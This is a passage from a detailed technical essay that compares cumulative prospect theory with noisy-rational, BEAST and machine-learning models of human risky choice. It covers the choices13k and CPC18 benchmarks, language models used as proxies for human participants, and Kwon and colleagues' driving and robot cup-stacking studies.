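A simpler theory would apply the weighting function to each outcome's own probability. This can rate an option above one that pays more in every case. Suppose a lottery has ten equally likely prizes of $90, $91 and so on up to $99. A 10% chance has a weight of 0.186, so the ten weights add up to 1.86. The lottery then scores about 102, while a certain $100 scores 57.5. The simpler theory therefore predicts that people will give up $100 for a lottery that can't pay more than $99.

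The lottery is a dominated option, meaning that another option gives at least as good a chance of reaching every amount, and a better chance of reaching some. In the 1979 version of prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky avoided such predictions by assuming that people first throw out any obviously dominated option. CPT doesn't need this assumption, because the lottery's decision weights are successive differences that add up to w⁺(1), which is 1, so its score cannot exceed the value of its best prize, 57.0.

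Prelec's description of gambles in *The Probability Weighting Function* (1998) shows why this works in general. A gamble with two prizes offers some chance of getting at least the value of the smaller prize, and a lower chance of also getting the extra value of the larger one. Improving a gamble raises at least one of these chances and lowers none. If the weighting function always rises with probability, the gamble's total value must rise too.

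When γ is very low, the 1992 weighting function does not always increase with probability. At γ = 0.2, a 10% chance gets a weight of 0.058 and a 50% chance only 0.054, so the model predicts that people would prefer a 10% chance of a prize to a 50% chance of the same prize. Kwon and colleagues allow γ to take any value from 0 to 1, which includes such cases.

People sometimes pick a dominated option when a problem's wording hides the dominance. Tversky and Kahneman acknowledged that CPT, because it respects dominance, can no longer explain those choices. It is also unsettled whether people weight outcomes by rank. According to *Empirical Validity of Cumulative Prospect Theory* (2020), earlier tests of rank dependence are hard to interpret without a model of the noise in people's choices. The paper's own experiment, which assumed no particular shape for the value or weighting curves, found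 no sign that rank affects the weights.

### From values to choice probabilities

CPT by itself predicts that a person will take the $100 every time, but real choices are less consistent. *Cumulative Prospect Theory's Functional Menagerie* (Stott, 2006) lists eight papers in which people faced the same pair of gambles more than once and typically changed their answer 10% to 30% of the time. How often a person accepts a bet can depend on the size of the prize. In a 1951 experiment by Frederick Mosteller and Philip Nogee, one participant could take a bet that gave him a 33% chance of winning a prize and otherwise lost him 5 cents. He never took it when the prize was 7 cents and always took it at 16 cents, and his acceptance rate rose smoothly between those amounts.

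Kwon and colleagues add this randomness by putting CPT values into the softmax formula in place of expected rewards. At θ = 0.1, the probability of choosing the certain $100 is then 79%, compared with 40% under the noisy-rational model. The two values of θ aren't strictly comparable, because CPT values and dollars are on different scales. But with CPT values, the $100 is the more likely choice at any θ above zero.

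If γ and δ are 1, decision weights equal probabilities and CPT reduces to expected utility, with utilities that depend on gains and losses. If α, β and λ are also 1, values equal dollar amounts, so CPT reduces to expected reward and the formula becomes the noisy-rational model. A CPT model with free parameters can therefore always fit a set of choices at least as well as the noisy-rational model. Only its predictions of new choices can show whether the extra parameters help.

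Kwon and colleagues also depart from the 1992 theory by rescaling each option's decision weights to add up to 1. This makes no difference when an option has only gains, but the weights for the die bet add up to 0.87, and rescaling them changes its value from −1.4 to −1.6. Rescaling can also bring back the problem that cumulative weighting solved. With the median parameters, an even chance of winning $100 or one cent scores 24.2. An even chance of winning $100 or losing one cent is plainly worse, but it scores 27.7 after rescaling.

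Softmax depends on the difference between two values, so its predictions change with the size of the stakes. If the choice is between $1 and an 80% chance of $1.30, the difference shrinks so much that the model gives the safe option a probability of only 51% at θ = 0.1. A rule based on the ratio of the values would give the same prediction at both scales. Stott tested 256 combinations of value function, weighting function and choice rule on 96 people, each of whom made 90 choices. A ratio rule did well, but the best combination used softmax, a power function for value and a weighting function that Prelec proposed.

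### Prelec's weighting function

Prelec's function has one parameter, written here as a to keep it apart from the value exponent:

w(p) = exp(−(−ln p)^a)

When a is 1, the function leaves probabilities unchanged. As a falls towards 0, the curve flattens until every probability between 0 and 1 has nearly the same weight. Prelec's curve crosses the line w(p) = p at 1/e, or about 37%, whatever the value of a. Tversky and Kahneman's median parameters imply nearby crossing points of 34% for gains and 38% for losses. A second version, exp(−b·(−ln p)^a), adds a parameter b that can move the crossing point. A higher b lowers all the weights.

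Tversky and Kahneman chose their function because it was simple and fitted well, whereas Prelec derived his from a condition on preferences. Suppose a person finds a certain $10,000 exactly as good as a 1/2 chance of $30,000, and a 1/2 chance of $10,000 exactly as good as a 1/6 chance of $30,000. (Expected utility would require 1/4 instead of 1/6.) Suppose we then square all the probabilities, as if each bet had to succeed twice in a row, and replace the $10,000 in both comparisons with the sum that the person finds exactly as good as a 1/4 chance of $30,000. Under Prelec's condition, a 1/4 chance of that sum must be exactly as good as a 1/36 chance of $30,000.

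For ordinary probabilities, the choice of function makes little difference. With a = 0.65, the value Prelec used to compare the functions, both give a 5% chance a weight of 0.13. Prelec's function gives the 80% chance of $130 a value of 49.7 instead of 44.0, which is still below the value of the $100. But at one in a million, Prelec's weight is about 18 times as large as Tversky and Kahneman's. Tversky and Kahneman endorsed their function only for probabilities between 5% and 95%, and noted that people may either greatly overweight very small probabilities or ignore them. A rare crash falls outside that range, so the data can't show which function a robot should use to predict how people respond to it.

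### Where the reference point lies

The calculations so far treat the $100 as a gain. But someone who regards the $100 as already theirs would see the gamble as an 80% chance of gaining $30 and a 20% chance of losing $100. With the median parameters, the gamble scores −21.2, against 0 for keeping the $100. Someone who was counting on $130 would see the $100 as a certain loss of $30, which scores −44.9, and the gamble as a 20% chance of losing $130, which scores −41.9. The theory predicts that this person would gamble, because the gamble has the higher score.

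CPT has no rule for choosing among these reference points. Baillon, Bleichrodt and Spinu (2020), in *Searching for the Reference Point*, compared six rules in an experiment with payoffs of up to a week's salary. More than 60% of the participants used either the status quo or MaxMin. In MaxMin, people find the worst outcome of each option and take the best of these as their reference point, since they can be sure of getting at least that much. At most 20% of participants used a rule based on what they expected to receive.

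A choice with one certain option can't distinguish between many of these rules. In the $100 example, the reference point is $100 under MaxMin, but also under the rules that use the most probable payoff or the smaller of the two options' best payoffs. Baillon and colleagues therefore had to design choices in which the rules gave different reference points.

Shifting every reward by the same amount can turn gains into losses and reverse the choice CPT predicts, but it leaves the noisy-rational model's predictions unchanged. A robot designer using CPT with a reward function written in points must therefore also decide which score the person would regard as breaking even.

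### How stable the parameters are

Designers often need parameter values before they have much data about a particular person. The 1992 medians are an obvious choice, but other experiments have produced very different values. Stott's median exponent for the value function was 0.19, while Tversky and Kahneman's was 0.88. He also fitted a weighting function with separate parameters for its bend and height. The curve was almost straight, and its height parameter was 1.40, compared with an average of 0.65 in earlier studies.

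Stott suggested several reasons. His gambles involved sums of up to £40,000, though he scaled the actual payments down to a maximum of £5, and he chose questions to help separate the parameters. Small details may also matter. He cites an experiment in which changing the font size altered people's risky choices.

Part of the difficulty is that the parameters can offset one another, so different combinations can fit the same choices. A lower value exponent makes a person more cautious about gains, and a higher weighting curve makes them less cautious. The gamble is worth about $52 under Stott's medians and $74 under the 1992 medians, so both sets predict that people will take the $100. But the caution comes almost entirely from probability weighting in the 1992 set and entirely from the value curve in Stott's.

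The two sets of parameters give very different values for unlikely gains. For a 10% chance of $100, the 1992 medians imply a value of about $15, and Stott's imply less than one cent. The medians need not describe any actual person, and few people would sell that chance for a cent. Still, the comparison shows that a robot needs to observe a person's choices about both likely and unlikely gains to learn which parameters to use.

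## How well rival models predict risky choices

Whether CPT's extra parameters help a robot depends on how well CPT predicts new choices. A flexible model can predict these less accurately than a simpler one if it has fitted the quirks of a small sample, so researchers fit each model to some gambles and test it on others. For decades, the datasets were too small for this. Influential papers used a few dozen pairs of gambles, and the largest dataset had fewer than 300.

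### Ten thousand pairs of gambles

In *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making* (Science, 2021), Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues analysed choices between almost 10,000 pairs of gambles from their choices13k dataset. Online workers saw the payoffs and probabilities of two gambles and chose one. Their payment depended on one of their choices, picked at random. Each model predicted the share of people who would choose each gamble.

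The researchers used neural networks, which can approximate almost any function, but restricted each network to the form of a theory. The expected-utility network could learn a utility curve of any shape, but had to use it in the expected utility formula, followed by softmax. Its score therefore approximates the best that any utility curve can achieve in that formula. The prospect-theory network could also learn a curve of any shape for weighting probabilities. The least constrained network took both gambles as input and could combine their payoffs and probabilities in any way.

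The table shows how often each model favoured the gamble that most people chose, in problems it had not been trained on. The mixture of theories is the researchers' own model.

| Model | What training could adjust | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | one utility curve | 81.41% |
| Prospect theory | one utility curve, one weighting curve | 82.33% |
| Mixture of theories | two of each curve, and when to use them | 84.15% |
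| Unconstrained network | any function of both gambles | 84.81% |

Probability weighting improved performance by less than one percentage point. The largest improvement came from letting the value of a gamble depend on what the other gamble offered, which neither expected utility nor prospect theory allows. Most of this improvement came from letting the utility of a payoff depend on all the other payoffs in both gambles. Letting the probabilities interact too added only slightly more.

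The mixture of theories captures most of this effect in a readable form. It has two utility curves, one symmetric and one that shows loss aversion, and two weighting curves, one that leaves probabilities unchanged and one that raises low probabilities. Two small networks take both gambles as input and set how the curves are blended. The best predictors of which utility curve applied were the largest payoff, the smallest payoff and how widely the payoffs varied. If every outcome of one gamble is better than every outcome of the other, the model skips the calculation and predicts that people choose the worse gamble at a fixed rate.

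CPT beat the simpler, non-cumulative form of prospect theory when the networks were trained on only as much data as earlier experiments had, but did slightly worse with the full dataset. The best probability weighting curve was much closer to a straight line than the curves in most applications of prospect theory. Peterson and colleagues attribute this partly to their wider range of gambles. A robot designer who borrows the 1992 parameters may therefore exaggerate how far people distort probabilities in everyday choices.

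*Decision-Making under Combinatorial Risk* (Hong, Fan and Wang, 2026) uses symbolic regression, in which a computer searches for the formula itself. The program evolves short formulas, using changes proposed by a language model, and keeps those that are most accurate for their length. On 8,931 choices13k problems, a formula that compares only the average payoffs, which is close to the noisy-rational model, reached 77.2% accuracy. Formulas with curved utility reached 81.3%, and one with the form of prospect theory reached 82.4%. Its weighting function is the two-parameter version of Prelec's, although that function was probably in the language model's training data.

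Accuracy of this kind only measures which side of 50% a prediction falls on. The mean squared error, which also penalises a prediction of 55% when 90% of people chose the gamble, is more relevant to a planner that averages over a person's possible actions. Guessing the same percentage for every problem gave an error of 0.0488. Comparing average payoffs cut this by 48%, the prospect-theory formula by 59% and the program's longest formula by 61%, even though the longest formula's accuracy was lower than the prospect-theory formula's.

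### BEAST

The model that has done best in open competitions has neither a utility curve nor a weighting curve. BEAST (Best Estimate and Sampling Tools) rests on the idea that people do not fully trust the odds in front of them and fall back on strategies that worked in situations that seemed similar. Agassi and Plonsky (2024), in *Beyond analytic bounds*, give its rule for choosing option A over option B:

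(EV_A − EV_B) + (ST_A − ST_B) + e > 0

EV is an option's average payoff and e is random error, which the model sets to zero when one option dominates the other. ST is the average of a small number of outcomes that the person imagines for that option. For each imagined outcome, the person uses one of four sampling rules:

- draw an outcome according to the stated probabilities;
- draw one as if all outcomes were equally likely;
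- take the worst outcome, if the two options' worst outcomes differ enough;
- draw according to the stated probabilities, but notice only whether the result is a gain or a loss.

In BEAST, a person applies the same rule to both options and imagines similar luck for both, so each draw compares what they would get from one option with what they would miss from the other. This makes the model's predictions sensitive to anticipated regret.

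In the choice between the certain $100 and the 80% chance of $130, the gamble's average payoff is $4 higher, and draws at the stated probabilities favour it by the same amount on average. But if a person treats both outcomes of the gamble as equally likely, it is worth only $65, which is $35 less than the certain payment. The worst-outcome rule favours the certain payment by $100, and the gain-or-loss rule also favours it, because the gamble may pay nothing. If a person draws at the stated probabilities half the time and splits the other half equally among the other three rules, the total, including the $4 difference in average payoffs, favours the certain payment by more than $16 on average.

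When both probabilities are cut to a quarter of their original values, the worst outcome of each option is $0, so the worst-outcome rule no longer favours either. Treating the outcomes as equally likely now favours the $130 gamble, which averages $65 against $50 for the other option. BEAST can therefore produce the common-ratio effect without distorting any probability.

*Predicting human decisions with behavioral theories and machine learning* (Plonsky, Apel and colleagues, 2019) describes CPC18, a competition with 20 entries to predict choices in 60 unseen problems. In some problems, people were not told the odds of one option, and people received feedback as they repeated their choices. The winning entry fed BEAST's predictions and 13 features based on BEAST's psychological assumptions into gradient boosting, a standard machine-learning method.

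The organisers scored each entry by how many people's choices one would have to average to predict the next person's choice better than the model did. The winner scored 23.7. An entry based on BEAST with no machine learning came second with 22.7, while the only entry that used no behavioural theory came 16th with 15.2. The organisers gave every team a BEAST baseline to build on, and three of the five had helped to develop BEAST. Its popularity among the entrants is therefore weak evidence for it, but its accuracy on problems that nobody had seen is stronger evidence.

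Plonsky and colleagues also compared BEAST directly with CPT on 48 problems with known odds and no feedback, where CPT should be at its strongest. BEAST had a mean squared error of 0.0100, compared with 0.0198 for a version of CPT that allows for randomness in people's choices and 0.1406 for a version that doesn't. These correspond to typical errors of about 10, 14 and 37 percentage points in the predicted share of people choosing an option. BEAST had an advantage because it was trained on more problems, including some with feedback and unknown odds. But the gap between the two versions of CPT is far larger than the gap between BEAST and the better version, so a robot that uses CPT also needs to model the noise in people's choices.

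The journal version of the paper, *Predicting human decisions with behavioural theories and machine learning* (2025), reports that the hybrid, now named BEAST-GB, also predicted more accurately than neural networks trained on extensive data. BEAST can also help a network when data are scarce. *Cognitive Model Priors for Predicting Human Decisions* (2019) trained a network first on choices simulated by BEAST and then on people's real choices.

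### Strangers, familiar people and inattentive ones

A model that predicts one group of people well may predict another poorly. Thomas, Straub and colleagues (2024), in *Modelling dataset bias in machine-learned theories of economic decision-making*, found that models trained on laboratory choices did badly on the online choices in choices13k, and vice versa. One network had an error of 0.005 on laboratory problems and 0.028 on online ones.

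The online workers had chosen between dominated and dominating gambles at rates closer to 50-50, which suggested that some of them were guessing. When Thomas and colleagues added a share of guessers and extra noise to the laboratory-trained network, its error on choices13k fell to 0.015. The mixture of theories sets a fixed rate for choosing dominated gambles, and part of that rate may reflect inattentive workers. A robot trained on choices13k could likewise overestimate how randomly an attentive person chooses.

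Agassi and Plonsky investigated why CPT had predicted best in a 2022 comparison of 58 models, which left out BEAST because its choice probabilities cannot be written as a formula. They reran the comparison on 15 of the datasets with BEAST included. CPT with Prelec's weighting function still predicted best when each model had been fitted to other choices by the same person. For people whose choices had not been used for fitting, BEAST was about as accurate as CPT on gambles that mixed gains and losses.

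The models' performance also depended on how researchers chose the gambles. An adaptable version of BEAST beat all 58 models in the only two datasets containing only randomly selected gambles, but the original version did badly on gambles that experimenters had designed to shift people's choices in predictable ways. A robot may therefore lose little by using CPT if it works with the same person every day, but it has less reason to prefer CPT if it meets strangers.

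Averages over many people can also hide how each one decides. Seror (2026), in *How Many Mechanisms?*, measured how well a few simple rules could explain each person's choices. The three most useful of the six substantive rules he tested were to follow the payoff comparison with the sharpest contrast, to compare the most likely payoffs, and to avoid the largest possible regret. Together, these three recovered 82% of the structure that all six could recover.

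For 61.5% of the 686 people in the CPC18 data, choices were more concentrated on a few rules than a CPT model fitted to that person would produce. The figure for BEAST was 52.9%. However, on a scale from 0 to 1, the concentration exceeded its mechanical minimum by only 0.028 on average. The CPT figure also dropped to 23% when Seror accounted for the gambles each person had faced. These results are evidence that both models miss something about individuals, but weaker evidence that a short list of rules would predict them much better.

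### Language models as stand-ins for people

Language models are trained on a great deal of text about human behaviour, so a designer might use one to predict what a person would do. In 2024 Ryan Liu and colleagues tested GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus, Llama 3 and other models of the time on gambles from choices13k. Whether asked to simulate people or to predict their choices, the models gave answers that were closer to maximising the average payoff than people's choices were. A robot that relied on those answers would have repeated the main error of the noisy-rational model.

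Better reasoning does not seem to make a language model a better substitute for human participants. Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik gave the gambles from their 2026 experiment to 20 language models as well as to people. The models trained to reason at length tended to choose like expected-payoff maximisers and were insensitive to whether a problem was framed as gains or losses. Conversational models chose slightly more like people, but the order of the options also affected their choices. Because the models were making their own choices, the results do not show how well they would predict someone else's.

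Training language models on human choices is more promising. *Predicting Human Choice Between Textually Described Lotteries* (2025) examined gambles described in words instead of numbers. Language models fine-tuned on people's choices predicted them better than hybrids that included BEAST, although such hybrids usually do better on numerical gambles.

Centaur applies the same approach on a much larger scale. According to heise online's *Study*, its developers fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3.1 70B model on more than 10 million human decisions from psychology experiments. The training data included choices13k and CPC18, and the main test used people left out of training. Success on this test shows that Centaur can predict the choices of new people, but not necessarily choices between new gambles, because its training data could include other people's answers to the same problems.

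Centaur's developers also reported good predictions in tasks outside the training set. Sabrina Namazova and colleagues replied in 2025 that predicting choices is easier than simulating a participant. They found that Centaur predicted accurately, but the behaviour it generated on its own differed systematically from people's. A robot that predicts one action at a time might work despite this weakness, but one that trains against a simulated partner would learn to respond to behaviour that real people don't show.

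### What an engineer gives up by using CPT

On the choices13k dataset, a model based on average payoffs is about 77% accurate, prospect theory is about 82% accurate, and a fully unconstrained model gains another 2.5 points. Prospect theory thus provides about two-thirds of the improvement that the unconstrained model achieves over average payoffs. A robot that needs accurate probabilities loses more by using prospect theory, because cumulative prospect theory's squared error was about twice that of the BEAST model in the CPC18 comparison.

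CPT has the advantage of valuing each option separately, so a robot can score every action once and put any number of scores into the softmax formula. The unconstrained network and the mixture of theories were built for pairs of gambles. CPT also gives an explicit probability for each choice, which makes it easier to infer rewards from choices. The original BEAST has to simulate its predictions, and Agassi and Plonsky had to fit it by trying a grid of parameter values. *Using Machine Learning to Create an Adaptable, Scalable, and Interpretable Behavioral Model* removes much of this difficulty with a version of BEAST that ordinary neural-network training can fit. This version predicted choices about as well as deep networks did.

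All these comparisons use gambles for money with the payoffs shown on a screen, but people doing physical tasks rarely see the risks presented that way. Hong and colleagues studied a case in between, asking 2,640 people to play a supplier who could offer a promotion to one of two customers and who earned a fixed amount for each customer who bought. In one problem, the promotion would raise customer A's chance of buying from 10% to 11%, or customer B's from 5% to 10%. Half the participants saw only these figures, while the others also saw the resulting probabilities of making no sales, one sale or two.

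When people saw only the customers' figures, a crude rule predicted the majority's choice in 88% of test problems. The rule was to promote to whichever customer would then be more likely to buy. CPT, applied to the probabilities of zero, one and two sales, predicted the majority's choice in 89%. In the example, the rule selects customer A, although promoting to B adds five times as much to expected sales. When people could see the probability of each sales total, the rule's accuracy fell to 72% and CPT's to 82%.

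CPT still had a lower squared error than the crude rule in the group that saw only the customers' figures. But the search program found formulas that did better than CPT for this group without using the probability of each total. These formulas combined a customer's final chance of buying with the size of the increase.

A driver approaching a yellow light is in a similar position, with a speed and a distance to base the decision on. CPT may predict the driver's choices reasonably well, but its parameters could reflect a rule about speed and distance. If so, they need not stay the same at a different junction.

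## Why added noise cannot explain risk-averse choices: the driving and cup-stacking studies

However much noise a designer adds to the noisy-rational model, it never predicts that people are more likely to choose the option with the lower expected reward. When most people do choose that option, the designer therefore cannot correct the robot's predictions by assuming that people are noisier than expected. Kwon and colleagues introduced this problem to human-robot interaction in 2020, with a survey about driving, two cup-stacking studies and a maze game.

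In the cup-stacking task, a person and a robot arm stack five cups into a tower. The stable tower never falls and earns 20 points. The unstable tower takes less work and earns 105 points if it stands, but it falls 80% of the time and then earns nothing, according to the researchers' post for the Stanford AI Lab. It is therefore worth 0.2 × 105 = 21 points on average, one more than the stable tower. In an online version of the task, 84% of 50 people chose the stable tower.

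### Why no value of θ fits

Let R be the expected reward of the better of two actions and r that of the worse one. The noisy-rational model gives the worse action the probability

P(worse) = exp(θ·r) / [exp(θ·r) + exp(θ·R)] = 1 / [1 + exp(θ·(R − r))]

R − r is positive and θ is never negative, so the exponential on the right is at least 1 and the probability of the worse action is at most 1/2. It equals 1/2 only when θ is 0. With more than two actions, the ratio of the worse action's probability to the better one's is exp(−θ·(R − r)), which is at most 1, so a worse action is still never more likely than a better one.

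The usual way to fit θ is to pick the value that makes the observed choices most probable. Suppose a share q of people choose the worse action, and the model gives that action a probability P. The logarithm of the probability of the data, per person, is

q·ln P + (1 − q)·ln(1 − P)

This increases with P until P reaches q. If q is more than half, P cannot reach it, because P is at most 1/2. The best fit is then P = 1/2, which means θ is 0. A robot that fitted the model to the cup choices would therefore conclude that people pick towers at random. But 42 of the 50 people chose the stable tower, and if they had picked at random, the chance of at least that many choosing it would be less than one in a million.

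Other common kinds of noise have the same limit. If each person has their own θ, the prediction for the group is an average of numbers that are all at most 1/2. If some people guess at random, the prediction moves towards 1/2 but never past it. A negative θ would fit the cup choices, but it would also imply that people prefer a certain $100 to a certain $130.

### What the proof takes for granted

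The proof assumes that the robot knows the rewards and that people value points in proportion to their number. A curved utility removes the problem for any single choice. If utility is the number of points raised to some power, the stable tower is the better option for any power below about 0.97, and at that power the curve is almost a straight line. With a square-root curve, the stable tower has a utility of 4.47 and the unstable one an expected utility of 2.05. With these utilities and θ = 0.68, the softmax formula gives the stable tower a probability of 84%, the same as the observed share. Kwon and colleagues' claim that the noisy-rational model cannot represent such people therefore holds only if the model uses the points themselves as utilities.

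Although a utility curve can easily fit one choice, the common-ratio effect shows that no single curve fits people's choices across several gambles. Rabin's argument also shows that a curve over total wealth cannot plausibly explain caution over small sums.

People may also dislike a collapse for reasons that the points don't capture. If a collapse bothers someone as much as losing 1.25 points would, an 80% chance of it cancels the unstable tower's one-point advantage. Anyone who minds it more than that maximises expected reward by building the stable tower. But the stable tower also takes more work, which favours the unstable one. The true ranking of the two towers therefore depends on small differences in how much a person minds a collapse or extra work, which the robot cannot observe.

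A further assumption is that the noise enters after a person has valued the options. In *Noisy Preferences in Risky Choice*, Bhatia and Loomes (2017) studied what happens when the valuations themselves fluctuate. In one example, a person chooses between a certain $5 and an even chance of $10. The exponent of their utility curve varies uniformly between 0.4 and 1.4, so they are slightly risk-averse on average, and softmax with θ = 1 then adds the usual noise. This person takes the gamble 53% of the time. When the exponent is high, they can value the gamble much more than the certain $5, and they usually take it. When the exponent is low, they value the $5 only slightly more, so the softmax noise often leads them to gamble anyway.

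Fluctuating preferences can also produce caution. Bhatia and Loomes showed that a person whose probability weighting varies around the true probabilities may mostly choose a certain $8 over an 80% chance of $10, although both are worth the same on average. The same person mostly prefers the $10 gamble when the choice is between a 25% chance of $8 and a 20% chance of $10.

Noise of this kind could therefore explain some risk-averse majorities, but not the one in the cup task. With an average exponent of 1 and the same amount of fluctuation, the unstable tower would get about 56% of the choices. Varying the probability weighting instead gives about the same figure.

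### The yellow-light survey

For the driving study, Kwon and colleagues recruited 30 Americans through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Participants imagined returning a rental car and approaching a yellow light. If they accelerated and the light turned red, they would get a $500 ticket. If they stopped, they would pay a fee for returning the car late.

The researchers set the chance of the light turning red at either 5% or 95%. In some questions, they told participants only that it might turn red. In others, they gave the exact chance or a record of earlier drivers, such as 19 red lights among 380 cars that had accelerated. Participants had either eight seconds to answer or as long as they wanted. Everyone answered all versions, with the timed questions always first, so any effect of time pressure can't be separated from the effect of practice.

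The expected cost of the ticket is $25 when the chance of a red light is 5%, and $475 when it is 95%. With the late fees in the survey, accelerating had the higher expected reward at 5%, and stopping had the higher expected reward at 95%. Most people stopped in both cases. In a later version of the paper, Kwon and colleagues report that the share who stopped ranged from 55% to 80% across eight conditions. With only 30 people, the lowest of these figures do not establish that most drivers would stop.

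The researchers fitted both models to these shares and measured the error as a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

D = p₁·ln(p₁/m₁) + p₂·ln(p₂/m₂)

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of people who stopped and accelerated, and m₁ and m₂ are the model's predictions of those shares. D is zero when the prediction is perfect. The paper reports the logarithm of D, so a more negative number means a better prediction.

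Across all conditions, the log KL divergence was −5.7 ± 3.3 for the CPT model and −3.3 ± 1.3 for the noisy-rational model. If about two-thirds of drivers stop, these values correspond to errors of roughly 4 and 13 percentage points. The two models were about equally accurate when the light usually turned red. The difference came entirely from the 5% condition, where most people chose the option with the lower expected reward.

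This is weaker evidence for CPT than it appears, because the model was fitted separately to each level of danger, and no single set of parameters had to account for both. The fitted curves for the 5% condition exaggerate both the chance of a red light and how bad it would be to run it, while those for the 95% condition distort almost nothing.

A single set of CPT parameters might not have fit both conditions. With Tversky and Kahneman's median parameters, a 5% chance of losing $500 is as bad as a certain loss of about $41, so CPT predicts that people will stop even when the late fee is somewhat above the expected loss of $25. But a 95% chance of losing $500 is only as bad as a certain loss of about $416, so the same parameters predict that people will accelerate if the late fee is between $416 and $475. The drivers' willingness to stop in both conditions does not clearly follow this usual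 fourfold pattern for losses.

The reported significance tests are also weak evidence about other drivers. For each condition, the researchers used a standard sampling algorithm to draw 30 sets of parameters from the range that fitted the data. The tests have 239 degrees of freedom overall, which matches eight conditions with 30 draws each, so drawing more sets would make the result look more certain even with no additional participants.

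In a follow-up simulation, Kwon and colleagues kept the 95% chance of a red light and invented groups of drivers, each accelerating more often than the last. The CPT model could match both the careful and the reckless groups, while the noisy-rational model could match only the careful ones. Because CPT can describe either kind of driver, it makes no firm prediction about drivers until something else has fixed its parameters.

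In the 5% condition, the noisy-rational model's error would make the autonomous car waiting to turn left more cautious. The model predicts at least a 50% chance that a person will accelerate, whereas only 20% to 45% of people did so in the eight conditions. Since the car should probably wait even with a 10% chance of acceleration, the better model would be unlikely to change the car's decision.

### Stacking cups with a robot

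The cup-stacking studies tested whether better predictions help a robot act. The online participants, 14 people from Stanford and 36 Mechanical Turk workers, read how many points each tower earned but learned the odds from videos. Stacking succeeded in all five videos of the stable tower and in one of the five videos of the unstable tower.

Among these participants, the CPT model reached a log KL divergence of −8.7 ± 3.0, while the noisy-rational model reached −1.3 ± 0.01. That is about the best the noisy-rational model could do. The proof shows that it can assign the stable tower a probability of at most 50%. Because 84% of participants chose that tower, the model's KL divergence cannot fall below 0.253, whose logarithm is −1.37.

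The −8.7 corresponds to an error of less than one percentage point. But the online study produced only one number for the models to fit, the 84%. Even with no losses in the task, CPT has three parameters that matter: the value exponent, the weighting parameter and θ. Many combinations of these give exactly 84%, and the square-root curve can also match it by adjusting θ alone. Kwon and colleagues acknowledge that the extra parameters could lead to overfitting, and point out that both models learned from the same amount of data. Equal data does not rule out overfitting, however, because a more flexible model needs more data.

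In the laboratory study, ten members of the Stanford community built towers with a Fetch robot arm. Six of them had used the robot before. Each person had ten practice rounds in mixed order, five with a robot that used the noisy-rational model and five with one that used CPT. They then built one tower with each robot, and the researchers balanced which robot came first.

People built the stable tower in 75% of trials. The noisy-rational robot first reached for a cup that belonged in the unstable tower, and this was often the cup the person wanted. It then had to replan. One participant said that "it tried to pick up the cup I wanted to grab". The CPT robot predicted the stable tower and picked up a cup that helped build it.

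| Measure | Result with the CPT robot | Test statistic, t(9) | Reported significance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completion time | shorter | 2.89 | p < .05 |
| Distance the robot's hand moved | shorter | 2.24 | p < .05 |
| Rated efficiency | higher | 3.01 | p < .05 |
| Preference for working with it | higher | 2.09 | p < .07 |
| Enjoyment, understanding and two ratings of prediction | higher | – | not significant |

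The improvement in completion time was large, at about 0.9 times its standard deviation across people. The result for distance is less certain. With ten people, a two-sided test at the 5% level requires a t value of at least 2.26, so 2.24 falls just short, although it would pass a one-sided test. The researchers treated distance as an indicator of safety because a robot that gets in someone's way has to take a longer path. Distance therefore measures interference, and the study did not measure collisions or near misses.

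On seven-point scales, people rated the CPT robot as more efficient but did not rate its predictions as significantly better, even though better prediction was the only intended difference between the robots. With six ratings and ten people, neither result is very informative.

The laboratory study supports the claim that a robot works better when it predicts the right tower, but it gives no particular support to using CPT for that prediction. A robot that always predicted the stable tower, because most people had built it, would have reached for the same cup, and Kwon and colleagues did not test such a robot.

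### Textbook parameters pick the wrong tower

CPT does not predict the stable tower unless its parameters are right. Kwon and colleagues fitted theirs to the choices, but a designer with no data might start with the medians that Tversky and Kahneman published. Applying those medians to the cup task, a calculation that appears in neither paper, gives:

- v(20) = 20^0.88 ≈ 14.0
- v(105) = 105^0.88 ≈ 60.1
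- w⁺(0.2) ≈ 0.261
- V(unstable tower) = 0.261 × 60.1 ≈ 15.7

The stable tower has a weight of 1, so its total is 14.0. The unstable tower therefore scores higher under the median parameters, and its lead is larger than in the average payoffs, because its total of 15.7 is the value of about 22.8 certain points. At θ = 1, the softmax formula gives the unstable tower a probability of 85%, almost the reverse of what people did. A robot with these parameters would have predicted the unstable tower with more confidence than the noisy-rational robot and reached for the same wrong cup.

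This is because winning with the unstable tower is fairly unlikely. CPT predicts that people are cautious about likely gains, such as an 80% chance of $130, but that they overweight a 20% chance of winning, which makes a gamble more attractive. Small changes to the calculation reverse the prediction, as the table below shows.

| Assumption | Stable tower | Unstable tower | Predicted choice |
|---|---|---|---|
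| Median parameters | 14.0 | 15.7 | unstable |
| Value exponent of 0.75 instead of 0.88 | 9.5 | 8.6 | stable |
| No probability weighting | 14.0 | 12.0 | stable |
| Reference point of 20 points instead of 0 | 0 | −8.0 | stable |

Each change is plausible. Stott's median exponent of 0.19 would favour the stable tower unless people treated the 20% chance as if it were more than 73%. The MaxMin rule gives the reference point in the last row, 20 points, because a person can be sure of getting that many. Someone who regards those points as already theirs sees the unstable tower as an 80% chance of losing 20 and a 20% chance of gaining 85. A single majority choice can't show which of these changes is right.

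### Odds learned from watching and trying

The third row of the table matters because the cup builders learned the odds from experience, whereas the 1992 medians come from choices with stated odds. Learning from experience tends to reduce the influence of rare events. The stable tower is the better option as long as people do not overweight the 20% chance, even if they do not underweight it.

The stable tower was chosen by 84% of participants. In the experiment by Hertwig and colleagues, a similar share, 80%, took a certain 3 points over a 10% chance of 32 after sampling the options. Only about half of those who read the odds did so.

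The videos in the online study showed the unstable tower succeeding at its true rate of one in five, so seeing too few successes cannot explain the online result. But *Are Probabilities Overweighted or Underweighted When Rare Outcomes Are Experienced (Rarely)?* found that people underweighted rare events even when their samples were representative and they judged the events' frequency accurately. In the laboratory, some people may also have seen too few successes by chance. Someone who tried the unstable tower five times during practice had a 33% chance of never seeing it stand.

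Learning from experience probably does not account for the whole effect. *A Description–Experience Framework of the Psychology of Risk* (Hertwig and Wulff, 2021) reports an average shift of 18.7 percentage points for such choices. If a majority would choose the unstable tower after reading the odds, as the medians predict, a shift of that size would still leave it with more than 30% of the choices, but it got 16%. An experiment that told half the participants about the 20% chance and showed the other half the videos would show how much the format matters, but Kwon and colleagues used only the videos and practice rounds.

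### The maze

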